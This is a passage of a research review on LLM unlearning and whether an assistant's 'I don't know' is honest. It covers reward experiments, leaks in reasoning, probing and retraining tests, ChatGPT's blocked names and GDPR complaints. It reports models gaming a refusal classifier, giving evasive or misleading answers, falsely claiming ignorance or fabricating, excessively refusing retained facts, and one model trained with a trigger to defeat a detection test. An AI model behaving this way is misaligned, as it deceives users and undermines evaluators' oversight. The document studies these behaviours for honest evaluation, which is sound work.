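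advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to forget ten famous people from RWKU, including Karl Marx and Bruce Lee. They tried four rewards, then asked 60 new questions about each person and had a separate language model label the answers. An answer could receive several labels. The table gives medians over the ten people for the 3-billion-parameter model.

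| What the reward favors | Reward for an answer | Useful on the broader topic (%) | Reveals facts about the person (%) | Refuses, claims ignorance or avoids the topic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forbidden words | 1 if it contains no listed term, otherwise 0 | 60.0 | 32.5 | 73.3 |
| No forbidden words and no refusal | 0 if it contains a listed term, otherwise 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − refusal probability) | 95.0 | 45.0 | 32.5 |
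| Useful answers on nearby topics | 0 for a refusal or a leak, rising to 1 for a useful answer | 98.3 | 1.7 | 82.5 |
| Refusal | Refusal probability | 6.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

All four rewards lowered the model's score on RWKU's questions about the forgotten people, so all four worked by the usual standard. The score dropped by 0.32 with the forbidden-word reward and 0.26 with the refusal reward, but the model trained with the refusal reward refused or avoided almost everything, while the one trained with the forbidden-word reward often gave useful answers. A developer could not have told from the forgetting score alone which kind of model had resulted.

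The same reward had different effects on models of different sizes. The smallest model avoided forbidden words by refusing or avoiding the topic in 98.3% of its answers. The largest refused or avoided the topic in only 18.3%, but half of its answers revealed facts about the person in words that were not on the list.

These labels can't separate honest answers from dishonest ones, because the last column combines open refusals, claims of ignorance and changes of subject. This is why answers trained with the reward for nearby topics could almost always be useful and still usually count as avoidance. That reward is zero for any refusal, so it penalizes "I don't know" as well as "I can't discuss this person".

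In one training example, the researchers asked the 7-billion-parameter model which martial art Bruce Lee had created. The model wrote about martial arts in general and offered taekwondo as an example of a style shaped by culture and the military. The answer earned the full reward even though it never told the user that it hadn't answered the question, and a reader could easily conclude that Lee invented taekwondo.

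The classifier that detected refusals was also easy to exploit. Under the reward against refusals, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered a question about Marx with several paragraphs about its programming, citing an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security". This was effectively a refusal, but the classifier did not recognize it as one. The answer also gave the user a misleading reason, since the model avoided the subject because of unlearning. Under the reward for refusals, another model answered a question about Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative", which the classifier accepted as a refusal.

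A reward can reinforce the desired answer only if the model sometimes produces it. Before GRPO, the researchers briefly fine-tuned all the models in the table on answers about nearby topics. Without that step, the larger models usually stated the forbidden facts in every sampled answer, so all the answers got the same reward and training had nothing to reinforce. To get open refusals, a developer would probably have to teach the model to give some before rewarding them.

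Balbastre and colleagues trained each model once per person and always took its most probable answer when testing. The exact percentages could change with another training run, but the differences between rewards are so large that chance is unlikely to explain them.

### Facts that remain in the reasoning

Unlike ordinary models, reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Evaluators can check these steps for the removed fact, which may appear there even if the answer omits it.

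In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) added written reasoning to TOFU's questions about invented authors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on this data, then tried several ways of making it unlearn some of the authors. One method trained only the final answer toward "I don't know". They scored forgetting from 0 to 1, separately for answers and reasoning, by how little the text resembled the original in wording and meaning. With this method, the score after removing two authors was 0.918 for answers but only 0.082 for reasoning. After removing ten, it was 0.772 for answers and 0.004 for reasoning.

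The experiment is good evidence that the model still held the facts, because the authors are invented and it could not have learned about them anywhere else. The result is unsurprising, since the training had ignored the reasoning. However, the scores combine several measures and do not show how often the reasoning stated the exact answer.

In *CiPO*, Li, Chen and Ding (2026) found the same pattern with facts about real public figures. They trained a similar model to answer "I don't know" to 130 questions, again without changing the reasoning. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 80.0% to 5.4%, but a judge's average score for leaks in the reasoning fell only from 0.79 to 0.64. In a second model, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 26.4%, but the leak score fell only from 0.87 to 0.85.

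The training also affected the models' answers about facts they were supposed to keep. In the first model, accuracy on questions outside the forget set fell from 79.1% to 10.4%, which Li and colleagues attribute to excessive refusals. The model may therefore have denied knowing many facts that it was not meant to forget.

In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to two reasoning models and tested them on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell to about 31% in both models. A judge found sensitive information in 19.7% of the smaller model's reasoning, down from 72.5% before unlearning, and in 31.2% of the larger one's, down from 86.5%.

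These figures are weaker evidence that the models withheld answers. The judge counted any relevant fact as a leak, as well as reasoning that correctly ruled out a wrong option, so not every leak contained the answer. The options also included the right answer, so the model could discuss it without remembering it. About 31% of the final answers were correct, so some of the leaking reasoning may have led to a correct final answer.

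A leak in a model's reasoning is evidence of false ignorance only if the model recalls the fact itself and then claims not to know it. Suppose the prompt does not supply Ilse Varnholt's birth date, but the model's reasoning contains "The newspaper says Ilse Varnholt was born on 4 March 1951". If the model then answers "I don't know", the leak is strong evidence that the answer is false. If the reasoning contains only "perhaps the early 1950s, but I can't tell", the same answer is honest. If the model reasons its way to the date but answers "I don't give out private people's birth dates", it has refused openly. A wrong final answer, such as the wrong letter on WMDP, isn't a claim of ignorance either.

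A single correct date could also be a lucky guess, so the evaluator should repeat the question and check how often a model that was not trained on the article produces the same date.

The absence of a fact from a model's reasoning is only weak evidence that the model has forgotten it. Yoon and colleagues trained one version of their model to replace both its reasoning and its answer with "I don't know". By the fourth pass through the training data, the model seemed to have completely forgotten the authors it was meant to forget. But when they forced it to skip the reasoning, its answers again overlapped heavily with the original answers.

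Wrong answers can be misleading too. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) reports that gradient ascent lowered the probability a model assigned to the correct solution steps but raised the probability it assigned to the correct final answer. When training updated all the weights, the answer's average log-probability per token rose by 0.975, making each token about 2.7 times as probable on average, but the model solved fewer problems.

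### Training the reasoning as well

Wang and colleagues extended RMU to unlearn the reasoning together with the answer. Their method, R²MU, cut leaks in the reasoning to 1.0% in the smaller model and zero in the larger one, while preserving most of the models' mathematical ability.

*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) found that unlearning suppresses the removed knowledge but makes the model's answers on that topic much worse. Maccoby and Wang tested several unlearning methods on R-TOFU and sorted the answers that did not leak the removed knowledge into fabrications, coherent statements of ignorance, and broken text. The table gives their results for 20 removed authors.

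| Method | Answers that do not leak (% of all) | Fabrication (% of those) | States ignorance (% of those) | Broken text (% of those) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19.0 | 94.7 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Gradient difference | 10.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 16.5 | 39.4 | 42.4 | 18.2 |
| R²MU | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 99.3 |
| REDaCT | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Almost none of R²MU's answers were readable, so they didn't leak the removed knowledge. The reasoning usually repeated endlessly and never reached an answer. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding about mathematics, because a model can solve equations normally and still break down when asked about a removed author.

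Among answers that didn't leak the removed knowledge, even training on "I don't know" produced nearly as many fabrications as admissions of ignorance. The method did better when it removed knowledge about only two authors, with 74.1% admissions and 18.5% fabrications.

Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, looked for the causes in the models' probabilities. Gradient ascent made the protected words less likely, but the probability moved mostly to other factual words and hardly at all to refusal words, so the models wrote fluent sentences with a different fact. After training on "I don't know", whether a model refused in its reasoning had little relation to whether it refused in its answer, so it could discuss the fact at length and then abruptly decline to answer. R²MU's changes spread to the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer, which fits the breakdowns that Maccoby and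 Wang observed.

Yan and colleagues address this by training the model on complete examples of how to decline. Another language model rewrites the original reasoning so that it turns toward uncertainty and ends in a refusal. When made to forget two authors, the smaller model scored 0.83 for forgetting in answers and 0.63 in reasoning. It also scored 0.92 on a new measure of replacement quality, which rewards fluent text without fabrications, compared with 0.02 for R²MU. Yoon and colleagues had earlier used a similar method, training a model on reasoning that imitates confusion before giving up.

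Both methods make the output more readable but create a new problem for honesty. The model expresses uncertainty in its reasoning because developers wrote that uncertainty into the training examples, whether or not the model still retains the fact. If the model does retain it, the reasoning now falsely claims ignorance too, and evaluators lose the evidence that exposed the false claim in the earlier experiments. The quality score can't detect this because it doesn't measure whether the uncertainty is real.

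Li and colleagues do not train the model to say it doesn't know, because an attacker can use consistent refusals to work out which facts a company removed. Instead, their method has the model generate a false answer and then write reasoning that leads to it. Training on these examples cut accuracy on the removed facts to 31.8% and left accuracy on the retained ones at 81.5%. The wider damage that Ye and colleagues found after counterfactual training therefore did not appear on these questions. But the method deliberately trains the model to fabricate, so users would receive invented details about real people, supported by plausible reasoning.

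REDaCT, Maccoby and Wang's own method, provides the clearest case of false ignorance. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses a small classifier to check each sentence of the model's reasoning for removed facts. When the classifier finds one, the program deletes that sentence and everything after it, inserts a learned signal that steers the model toward declining, and lets the model continue. The paper's example is a question about who wrote a novel called *Crimson Horizon*. The model begins to recall that Evelyn Desmet wrote it, and the program replaces this with a statement that the model doesn't have enough information to answer.

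In the test with 20 authors, the classifier flagged a leak for all 400 questions. Each time, the model had started to produce protected information but would have told the user that it didn't know. This result scores perfectly on Maccoby and Wang's measures, with no leaks in the answers, no fabrications and no broken text. The final reasoning also looks almost clean, so an evaluator would need the deleted draft to see what had happened.

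Maccoby and Wang trained the signal to produce the reply "I don't know", but the method does not depend on that wording. They could have trained it to produce "I can't share information about this author", which would have been true.

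## Tests of whether a model still holds the knowledge it denies

The drafts that REDaCT deletes are direct evidence that a model still had the answer, but evaluators seldom have such clear evidence. If an unlearned assistant says "I don't know" when asked for Ilse Varnholt's birth date, they have to look for the date in other ways. These tests can seem to conflict. After RMU, a model's internal states show almost no sign that it can identify the right answers, yet a little retraining on other facts brings most of those answers back. Both results can be true because "holding" a fact can mean at least three things.

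### Three senses of holding a fact

A model holds Varnholt's birth date behaviorally if some question, hint or unfinished sentence leads the model to state the date or reliably pick it from a list. It holds the date internally if someone can read the date from its activations, whatever the model says. It holds the date in its weights if slight retraining on other facts makes it able to give the date again.

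If a model gives a correct date more often than chance would allow, the date must be in its weights. A model that doesn't may still hold the date, because weights can contain facts that no question has yet elicited. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) similarly distinguishes between suppressing output, weakening the traces in internal states, and true removal, which would have to withstand an attacker with full access to the weights. It describes true removal from large language models as an open challenge.

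### How MASK establishes a belief

The MASK benchmark defines belief behaviorally, as a model's consistent answer to neutral questions. To check consistency, Ren and colleagues ask the same question three times. For true-or-false claims, they add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers conflict or the model lacks the knowledge, they record "no belief" and don't count anything the model says afterward as a lie.

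Another language model labels the position each answer takes, and it counts vague phrases such as "some people say" as no position. The researchers checked 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. They wrote scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone, but they don't test for the intention to deceive.

MASK does not count an answer as a lie if it is evasive or if the model has no belief on the question. It therefore never counts "I don't know" as a lie, so a good MASK score is no evidence against false claims of ignorance.

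The indirect questions are more useful for testing suppression. A model that has learned to deny Varnholt's birth date might still answer whether she turned 60 before or after the Japanese tsunami of 11 March 2011. She turned 60 a week before it. A model without the date would guess correctly half the time, so an evaluator needs several such questions. The evaluator should also put them to a model that never saw the newspaper article.

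### Questions that rule out wrong answers

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, used yes-no and multiple-choice questions to find facts that open questions miss. They distinguish removing a fact from burying it under false alternatives, which they call obfuscation. Their criterion is uncertainty, measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p(answer) × log p(answer)

The entropy of a model's answers is zero if the model puts all its probability on one answer, and highest if all answers are equally likely. After real unlearning, the entropy should match that of a model that never trained on the fact. Obfuscation only moves probability to a few false answers, so the entropy should stay below that level. A question that rules out those false answers may also bring back the right one.

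Sun and colleagues applied two methods to Llama 3.1 8B. One was Liu and colleagues' name-replacement method, and the other was a new method that trains the model to give every multiple-choice option the same probability. The table covers people the model was supposed to forget. Each question has five options, so random guessing scores 20% on average and the maximum entropy is 1.61.

| Version of Llama | Declines open questions (%) | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | Multiple-choice entropy |
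|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 74.3 | 0.18 |
| Name replacement | 9.2 | 36.7 | 1.10 |
| Equal probabilities | 92.7 | 18.9 | 1.61 |

After name replacement, the model usually answered open questions with invented facts, but it still chose the right multiple-choice option well above chance. For one pair of people, its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 71.8%. The yes-no questions were harder to interpret because the model said yes to every statement, true or false, so confirming the true ones doesn't show that it recalled them.

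Sun and colleagues conclude that their method removes the knowledge. The multiple-choice result can't establish this, because the method trains the model to produce equal probabilities. The yes-no questions are a fairer test. When forced to choose, the model answered yes to 78% of the true answers, compared with 58% and 66% of two sets of false ones. The gap could come from remaining knowledge, or the true answers may have sounded more plausible. There were also only 23 true answers. The method may well have removed the facts, but these tests can't rule out that the model's internal states or weights retain them.

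Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* that a model can score high on forget quality even when much of the supposedly forgotten information can be recovered.

### Reading recognition from internal states

Forensic examiners sometimes use a concealed information test on suspects who won't talk. They show the suspect several similar items, including one that only the culprit would recognize, such as the stolen ring, and look for a stronger bodily response to that item. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted the test to detect which answer a model recognizes, even if it gives another.

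The method presents a multiple-choice question and records the activations x at the last token of each option. On a set of questions that the model is known to answer correctly, it calculates a direction:

w = average over known questions of (x for the correct option − average x for the wrong options)

Subtracting the wrong options cancels much of what all the options share, such as the topic, and leaves what tends to distinguish right answers. For a new question, each option gets the score

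r = x · w

which is larger the further x points along w. The option with the highest score is the one the model is taken to recognize. In Gemma 2 9B, the signal was strongest in the middle layers, and ten known questions were enough to find a direction that worked almost as well as one based on 160.

Dingeto compares the results with an unknown-item baseline, which is how often the method picks the right option on questions the model can't answer. This baseline was usually somewhat higher than the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options, perhaps because the model had partial knowledge or the options contained clues.

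| Model | Picks out the right answer | Unknown-item baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to answer falsely | 0.70–0.87 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Gemma trained to answer falsely unless the prompt has a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma trained to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Gemma with its abilities locked behind a password | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma with internal "circuit breakers" against a topic | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
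| Gemma before RMU | 0.85 | not reported |
| Gemma after RMU | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Recognition stayed at 0.85 to 0.93 in most of the models modified to hide answers, although imitating a weaker model lowered it considerably. After RMU, recognition fell almost to the baseline. Dingeto found similar drops in models that other researchers had put through unlearning. In Qwen2.5 7B, recognition of biology answers fell from 0.85 to 0.36 after RMU and 0.38 after NPO. In Zephyr 7B, it fell from 0.91 to 0.46 after RMU and 0.51 after NPO, so some recognition probably remained.

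Gemma also seems to use this signal. When Dingeto added the direction w to a wrong option's activations, the model chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a random direction.

The method needs a list of candidate answers. For open questions, Dingeto collected candidates from the model's own sampled answers, but the evaluator would have to supply a date that the model never states. The method also can't distinguish an erased fact from one that the model never learned, since neither produces a signal. Developers can find out which it is by testing the model from before unlearning.

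The clearest evidence that recognition disappears only for the removed topic comes from a single RMU run on cybersecurity, and even that run affected other topics. Recognition of cybersecurity answers fell to 0.34, below its baseline of 0.42, but recognition also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. Other unlearning experiments found similar damage to neighboring topics.

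A model trained against the test can defeat it. Dingeto trained a model whose recognition fell to 0.34, against a baseline of 0.31, though it still answered 71% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained a trigger. Without the trigger, it answered only 11% correctly, far below chance. It must still have identified the right answers somewhere to avoid them so consistently, but the test didn't detect this.

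In these results, the models that hid answers gave wrong ones, and none said "I don't know". It is reasonable to expect that recognition would also survive training a model to claim ignorance, but that is an extrapolation.

### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning had really removed the founding year, the finished weights would be no different in any predictable way. In terms of information theory, if Y is the answer and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, removal means

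I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that the weights reveal about the answer. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an experiment.

One method is to make a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain it on 628 of them, and then test it on another 157. Because the facts are unrelated, knowing when one event happened doesn't help with the date of another. So if the model improves on the 157, those facts must still have been in its weights, and retraining made them accessible again.

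Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference and training on false answers, mostly with Llama 3 8B. The facts included years of 20th-century events, general exam knowledge and the hazardous topics in WMDP. They report

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was applied so heavily that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, retraining restored much of the accuracy on historical dates.

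The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% corresponds to a score of 57%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model has regained 32 of the 40 points that the original model scored above chance. This is about 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. The recovery rate for these birthdays was below 35% after gradient difference or training on false answers, though it stayed high after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which use fine-tuning to teach the model facts about invented authors, may overestimate how well unlearning works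 on facts about real people.

A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the test birthdays after retraining on the others, so the retraining itself taught it little about the ones in the test.

Ilse Varnholt's birth date falls between these two kinds of data. An assistant would have learned it in pretraining, like the historical dates, but from one newspaper article rather than the many documents that mention a famous event. Neither result shows how easily unlearning would remove a fact like this.

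To test whether retraining can recover facts that were hidden one by one, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts were still present. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. This suggests that the test works, but Deeb and Roger note that it could still fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. Recovering a fact is therefore strong evidence that the weights contain it, but failing to recover it is weaker evidence that they don't.

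### Why the tests disagree about RMU

Dingeto describes the knowledge as erased after RMU, while Deeb and Roger describe it as hidden, mostly because they use the word "erased" differently. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even though light fine-tuning may restore some of it, whereas Deeb and Roger would call that knowledge hidden.

The way RMU works could explain both results. RMU creates a meaningless internal state for the removed topic, which could swamp the signal that distinguishes the right option, so Dingeto's method can't detect it. But the weights that store the facts may be largely intact. If so, retraining on some of the removed facts would teach the model to stop producing the meaningless state, and the other facts would become usable again.

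Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, found that an unlearned model's activations can still contain information it was meant to forget. They attached a new output layer to each layer of an unlearned model, trained these output layers on 80% of the questions and answers in the forget set, and tested them on the rest. On one question whose correct answer was the year 2005, a Llama 2 model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a new output layer attached near its end produced 2005.

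They also prove that a model can carry a fact in its internal state without any effect on its output. The final layer turns the state R into a score for every possible token, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

scores = W × R + b, and P(token i) = exp(scoreᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(scoreⱼ)

If moving R in some direction v raises every score by the same amount, the increase cancels in the second formula and the probabilities don't change. A model could therefore encode Varnholt's birth date along v without affecting its output probabilities, but a new output layer with different weights could be trained to extract it.

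On WMDP's biology questions, these new output layers recovered hazardous content from a Zephyr model treated with RMU, although simpler probes had earlier found little in such models. This doesn't contradict Dingeto's result either. Dingeto looks for one direction that right answers share, whereas Reisizadeh and colleagues trained an entire output layer on the removed material. An entire layer can recover information that a single direction doesn't capture.

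A larger probe can also learn things the model didn't know. TOFU has 20 questions about each invented author, so a probe trained on most of them could learn enough about an author to help answer the rest. Deeb and Roger avoided this by using unrelated facts. Training the same probe on a model that was never trained on the invented authors would show how much of the apparent leakage comes from the probe.

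*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that unlearning leaves knowledge in place. In its experiments, unlearning hardly changed the model's internal states in the first two-thirds of the layers but changed them sharply after that. This makes it plausible that the model still processes the topic normally before late layers redirect the answer, though similar states don't prove that a particular fact survived.

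After RMU, a model's "I don't know" could therefore be accurate about what it can currently use, even though the date is still in its weights. That reply would not prove that a company had deleted the date.

### Failed access

A model can also fail to give an answer it holds even if it hasn't learned to hide it. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions and then tested it on general knowledge. Its score on TriviaQA's open questions fell from 65.03% to 43.95%, while its accuracy on non-medical multiple-choice questions rose from 64.8% to 65.5%.

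Chen and colleagues tested the model on the same facts with open and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on open questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. The model also still ranked the first token of the right answer near the top. The researchers call this factual access failure.

Much of the drop came from how the model expressed its answers. Of 300 questions that only the original model had answered correctly, 77.3% were failures because the answer was in the wrong format or too wordy for TriviaQA's strict scoring. With four sample questions and answers in the prompt, the model answered 90.0% of the 300 correctly. The 21-point drop therefore greatly exaggerates how much knowledge the model had lost. Calderon and colleagues' finding that models can recall many stored facts by reasoning is better evidence that they sometimes cannot recall a fact directly.

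Unlearning and refusal training also involve fine-tuning, so they could cause failed access too. If the model then says "I don't know", the reply is still false ignorance, but it comes from failed access rather than a learned denial. A developer can tell the two apart by asking the model about similar people who were never on the removal list. A learned denial should mostly affect the listed people, unless it has spread to others, while failed access should affect both groups.

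### Signals of a familiar name

Another group of experiments looks at how models decide whether to answer at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and looked for features that responded to names the model knew or didn't know. They scored each feature by

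separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Features that mark unknown names showed the reverse pattern. Some features worked across all four categories. One responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan".

Adjusting these features changed whether the model answered. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the 2-billion-parameter model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also declined a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The unknown-name feature also weakened the parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about a name.

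A model could therefore deny knowing a fact it holds because this familiarity signal misfires. But a strong signal for Varnholt's name would show only that the model had encountered her, perhaps in a concert program, not that it knew her birth date.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested whether signals of a model's familiarity with a name depend on how the question is worded. Probes learned to separate real Polish people and places from invented ones, using the model's internal state just before it answered. When Brzezinka translated the question from Polish to English but left the name unchanged, the probes kept 96–101% of their performance. With names they had not been trained on, they kept at least 98% in a family of Polish models but only 74–93% in Google's Gemma 4.

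Brzezinka also changed the familiarity signal directly. In Gemma 4 12B, shifting it one way raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and shifting it the other way cut refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero. Gemma 4 12B was the only model in the study that normally refused. Qwen3 14B also distinguished real names from invented ones internally, but it answered questions about obscure people with confident falsehoods, so a model can evidently detect that a name is unfamiliar without having learned to refuse.

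*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) added a stricter control for wording by comparing each probe with classifiers that used only the question's text and category. This was needed because all 147 of Qwen3 1.7B's refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, so a program could predict many of them just by looking for a recent year. The probe beat the best of these classifiers at predicting whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly, by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3 1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. The advantage in Llama 3.2 3B was 2.2 points, within the noise, but it was 18 to 25 points on two other sets of questions.

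Predicting whether an answer would be correct was harder. In Qwen, using the internal state improved predictions by at most 3 points over using the question alone. Without this comparison, a probe's reported accuracy may reflect information in the question instead of the model's knowledge.

Kazei also pushed Qwen's internal state toward refusal. The model then began its answers the way it normally begins refusals, but only about a third of the answers were refusals. Forcing the model to open with the same words had the same effect. Pushing the state away from refusal turned most refusals into false answers and left correct answers intact. This suggests that the push affects how the model begins its reply more than what it knows. If an evaluator suppresses a model's "I don't know" and the model then gives a date, the date could be invented.

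### Evaluating one "I don't know"

Suppose a company has used unlearning on its assistant at Varnholt's request, and the assistant now says "I don't know" when asked for her birth date. An evaluator has copies of the assistant from before and after unlearning, and a reference copy trained without the newspaper article. The test results below are invented.

The evaluator should first test the assistant from before unlearning. If that assistant gives 4 March 1951 no more often than the reference copy does in any of the tests, it probably never held the date. Otherwise, the evaluator should then question the unlearned assistant in several ways, using reworded questions, sentences to complete, sample answers in the prompt, space to reason before answering, and the question about the tsunami. The multiple-choice questions need the same repeated questioning and option controls that exposed uninformative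 "I don't know" choices in earlier experiments.

Suppose the unlearned assistant completes "Ilse Varnholt was born on" with the right date in 14 of 20 attempts, while the reference copy never does. The assistant clearly holds the date. If it readily gives the birth dates of other people with equally little coverage, its "I don't know" is probably a learned denial. If it also answers "I don't know" for them, but gives all the dates, including Varnholt's, once a few sample answers are added to the prompt, failed access is more likely.

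If no question produces the date, the evaluator can try the recognition test with 4 March 1951 and three other dates. One such test is weak evidence. In Dingeto's Gemma experiment, the method picked the right option in 85% of cases before unlearning and in 35% of cases for questions the model didn't know. An evaluator who thinks the chances are even beforehand should therefore conclude, if the right date comes first, that the probability that the assistant holds it is

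0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.35) = 71%

If another date comes first, the probability falls to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.65), or 19%. Repeating the test with other dates adds less evidence than independent tests would, because something unrelated to Varnholt could make 4 March 1951 come first each time. Running the same tests on the reference copy would show whether this is happening.

The retraining test needs other facts that the company tried to remove in the same way, so it can't be run if Varnholt's was the only request. If there were 200 requests, the evaluator could retrain the assistant on 160 of the birth dates and test it on the other 40, including hers. Suppose the assistant then picks the correct date from four options for 30 of the 40 people, while the reference copy, retrained in the same way, does so for 11. That would mean the company's method hides most birth dates instead of removing them. Varnholt's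 would then likely still be in the weights, but a correct answer about her would be more convincing evidence.

| Test results | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The assistant matched the reference copy on every test even before unlearning | Honest ignorance, with nothing to remove |
| The assistant states the date in some contexts but denies it when asked, and answers about similar people | False ignorance through a learned denial |
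| The assistant also fails on similar people, and sample answers or reasoning bring the dates back | Failed access |
| No question produces the date, but it repeatedly stands out in the assistant's internal states and not in the reference copy's | The assistant holds the date, but the cause of the reply is unclear |
| Questions and internal states reveal nothing, but retraining on other people's dates restores hers | Failed access caused by unlearning, with the date still in the weights |
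| The assistant held the date before unlearning and now matches the reference copy on every test, including retraining | Honest ignorance, though a better test could overturn this |
| Suppressing "I don't know" produces dates, but the right one no more often than in the reference copy | No evidence that the assistant holds the date |
| The reference copy also gives the right date | No verdict until the evaluator finds the other source |
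| The only evidence is a failed recognition test, and developers may have trained the assistant to defeat it | No verdict |

A company handling a single request often can't get as far as the retraining test, and it may not have a reference copy either. Without either one, it can't show that the assistant's "I don't know" is true, which is a reason to train the assistant to refuse openly instead.

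## Privacy refusals, blocked names and censored facts in released assistants

People who use a released assistant can't run most of these tests because they see only its reply, and the company may not explain what produced it. In late 2024, for example, ChatGPT users found that it would not print the name David Mayer. Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that it answered requests for the name with "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the conversation, so users had to open a new chat to continue.

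### Names that ChatGPT would not print

Users soon found other names that had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. He was actually the whistleblower who exposed the bribery. The dispute ended when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley, a law professor, had written about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT invented and attributed to a nonexistent Washington Post article.

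Ars Technica concludes that complaints about fabrications like these probably led to the other blocks too. That explanation fits the cases of Hood and Turley, but the pattern isn't consistent. ChatGPT still printed the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, and Turley said OpenAI had never contacted him.

OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. It removed that block within days but did not explain the other blocks. A news report archived in the AI Incident Database quotes a company spokesman who would not discuss individual cases but said ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy.

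The blocks came from a separate filter that checked the model's output in ChatGPT and stopped it before it reached the user. The same names worked normally in OpenAI's API, which developers use to access its models directly.

The filter's message "I'm unable to produce a response" was true, though it gave no reason. Some users instead saw "There was an error generating a response", which was misleading if the block was deliberate, because it suggested a malfunction. But neither message included a false claim that the model had no information about Hood, which training it to say "I don't know" might have produced.

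The filter blocked true statements about Hood as well as false ones, so ChatGPT could no longer say he had exposed the bribery. It also affected everyone who shared a blocked name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer.

Outsiders could exploit the filter too. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put Mayer's name in faint type in an image of a math equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A website owner could use a blocked name in the same way to keep ChatGPT from reading a page.

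### Accuracy and erasure under European law

The GDPR gives people two grounds for complaining about what an assistant says about them. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Article 17, the right to erasure, can also apply to accurate data. Ilse Varnholt was born on 4 March 1951. She could invoke Article 5(1)(d) if an assistant gave her birth date as 12 June 1948, and might invoke Article 17 even if it gave the correct date.

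The privacy group noyb has invoked the accuracy duty in two complaints against OpenAI. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). ChatGPT had given a wrong birth date for a public figure, who wanted OpenAI to correct or erase it. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it for certain prompts.

The second complaint, from March 2025, concerns a much more harmful fabrication. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, it said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and trying to kill a third, and had received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and gender of his children. The model may therefore have learned something about him, although it could have guessed some of these details.

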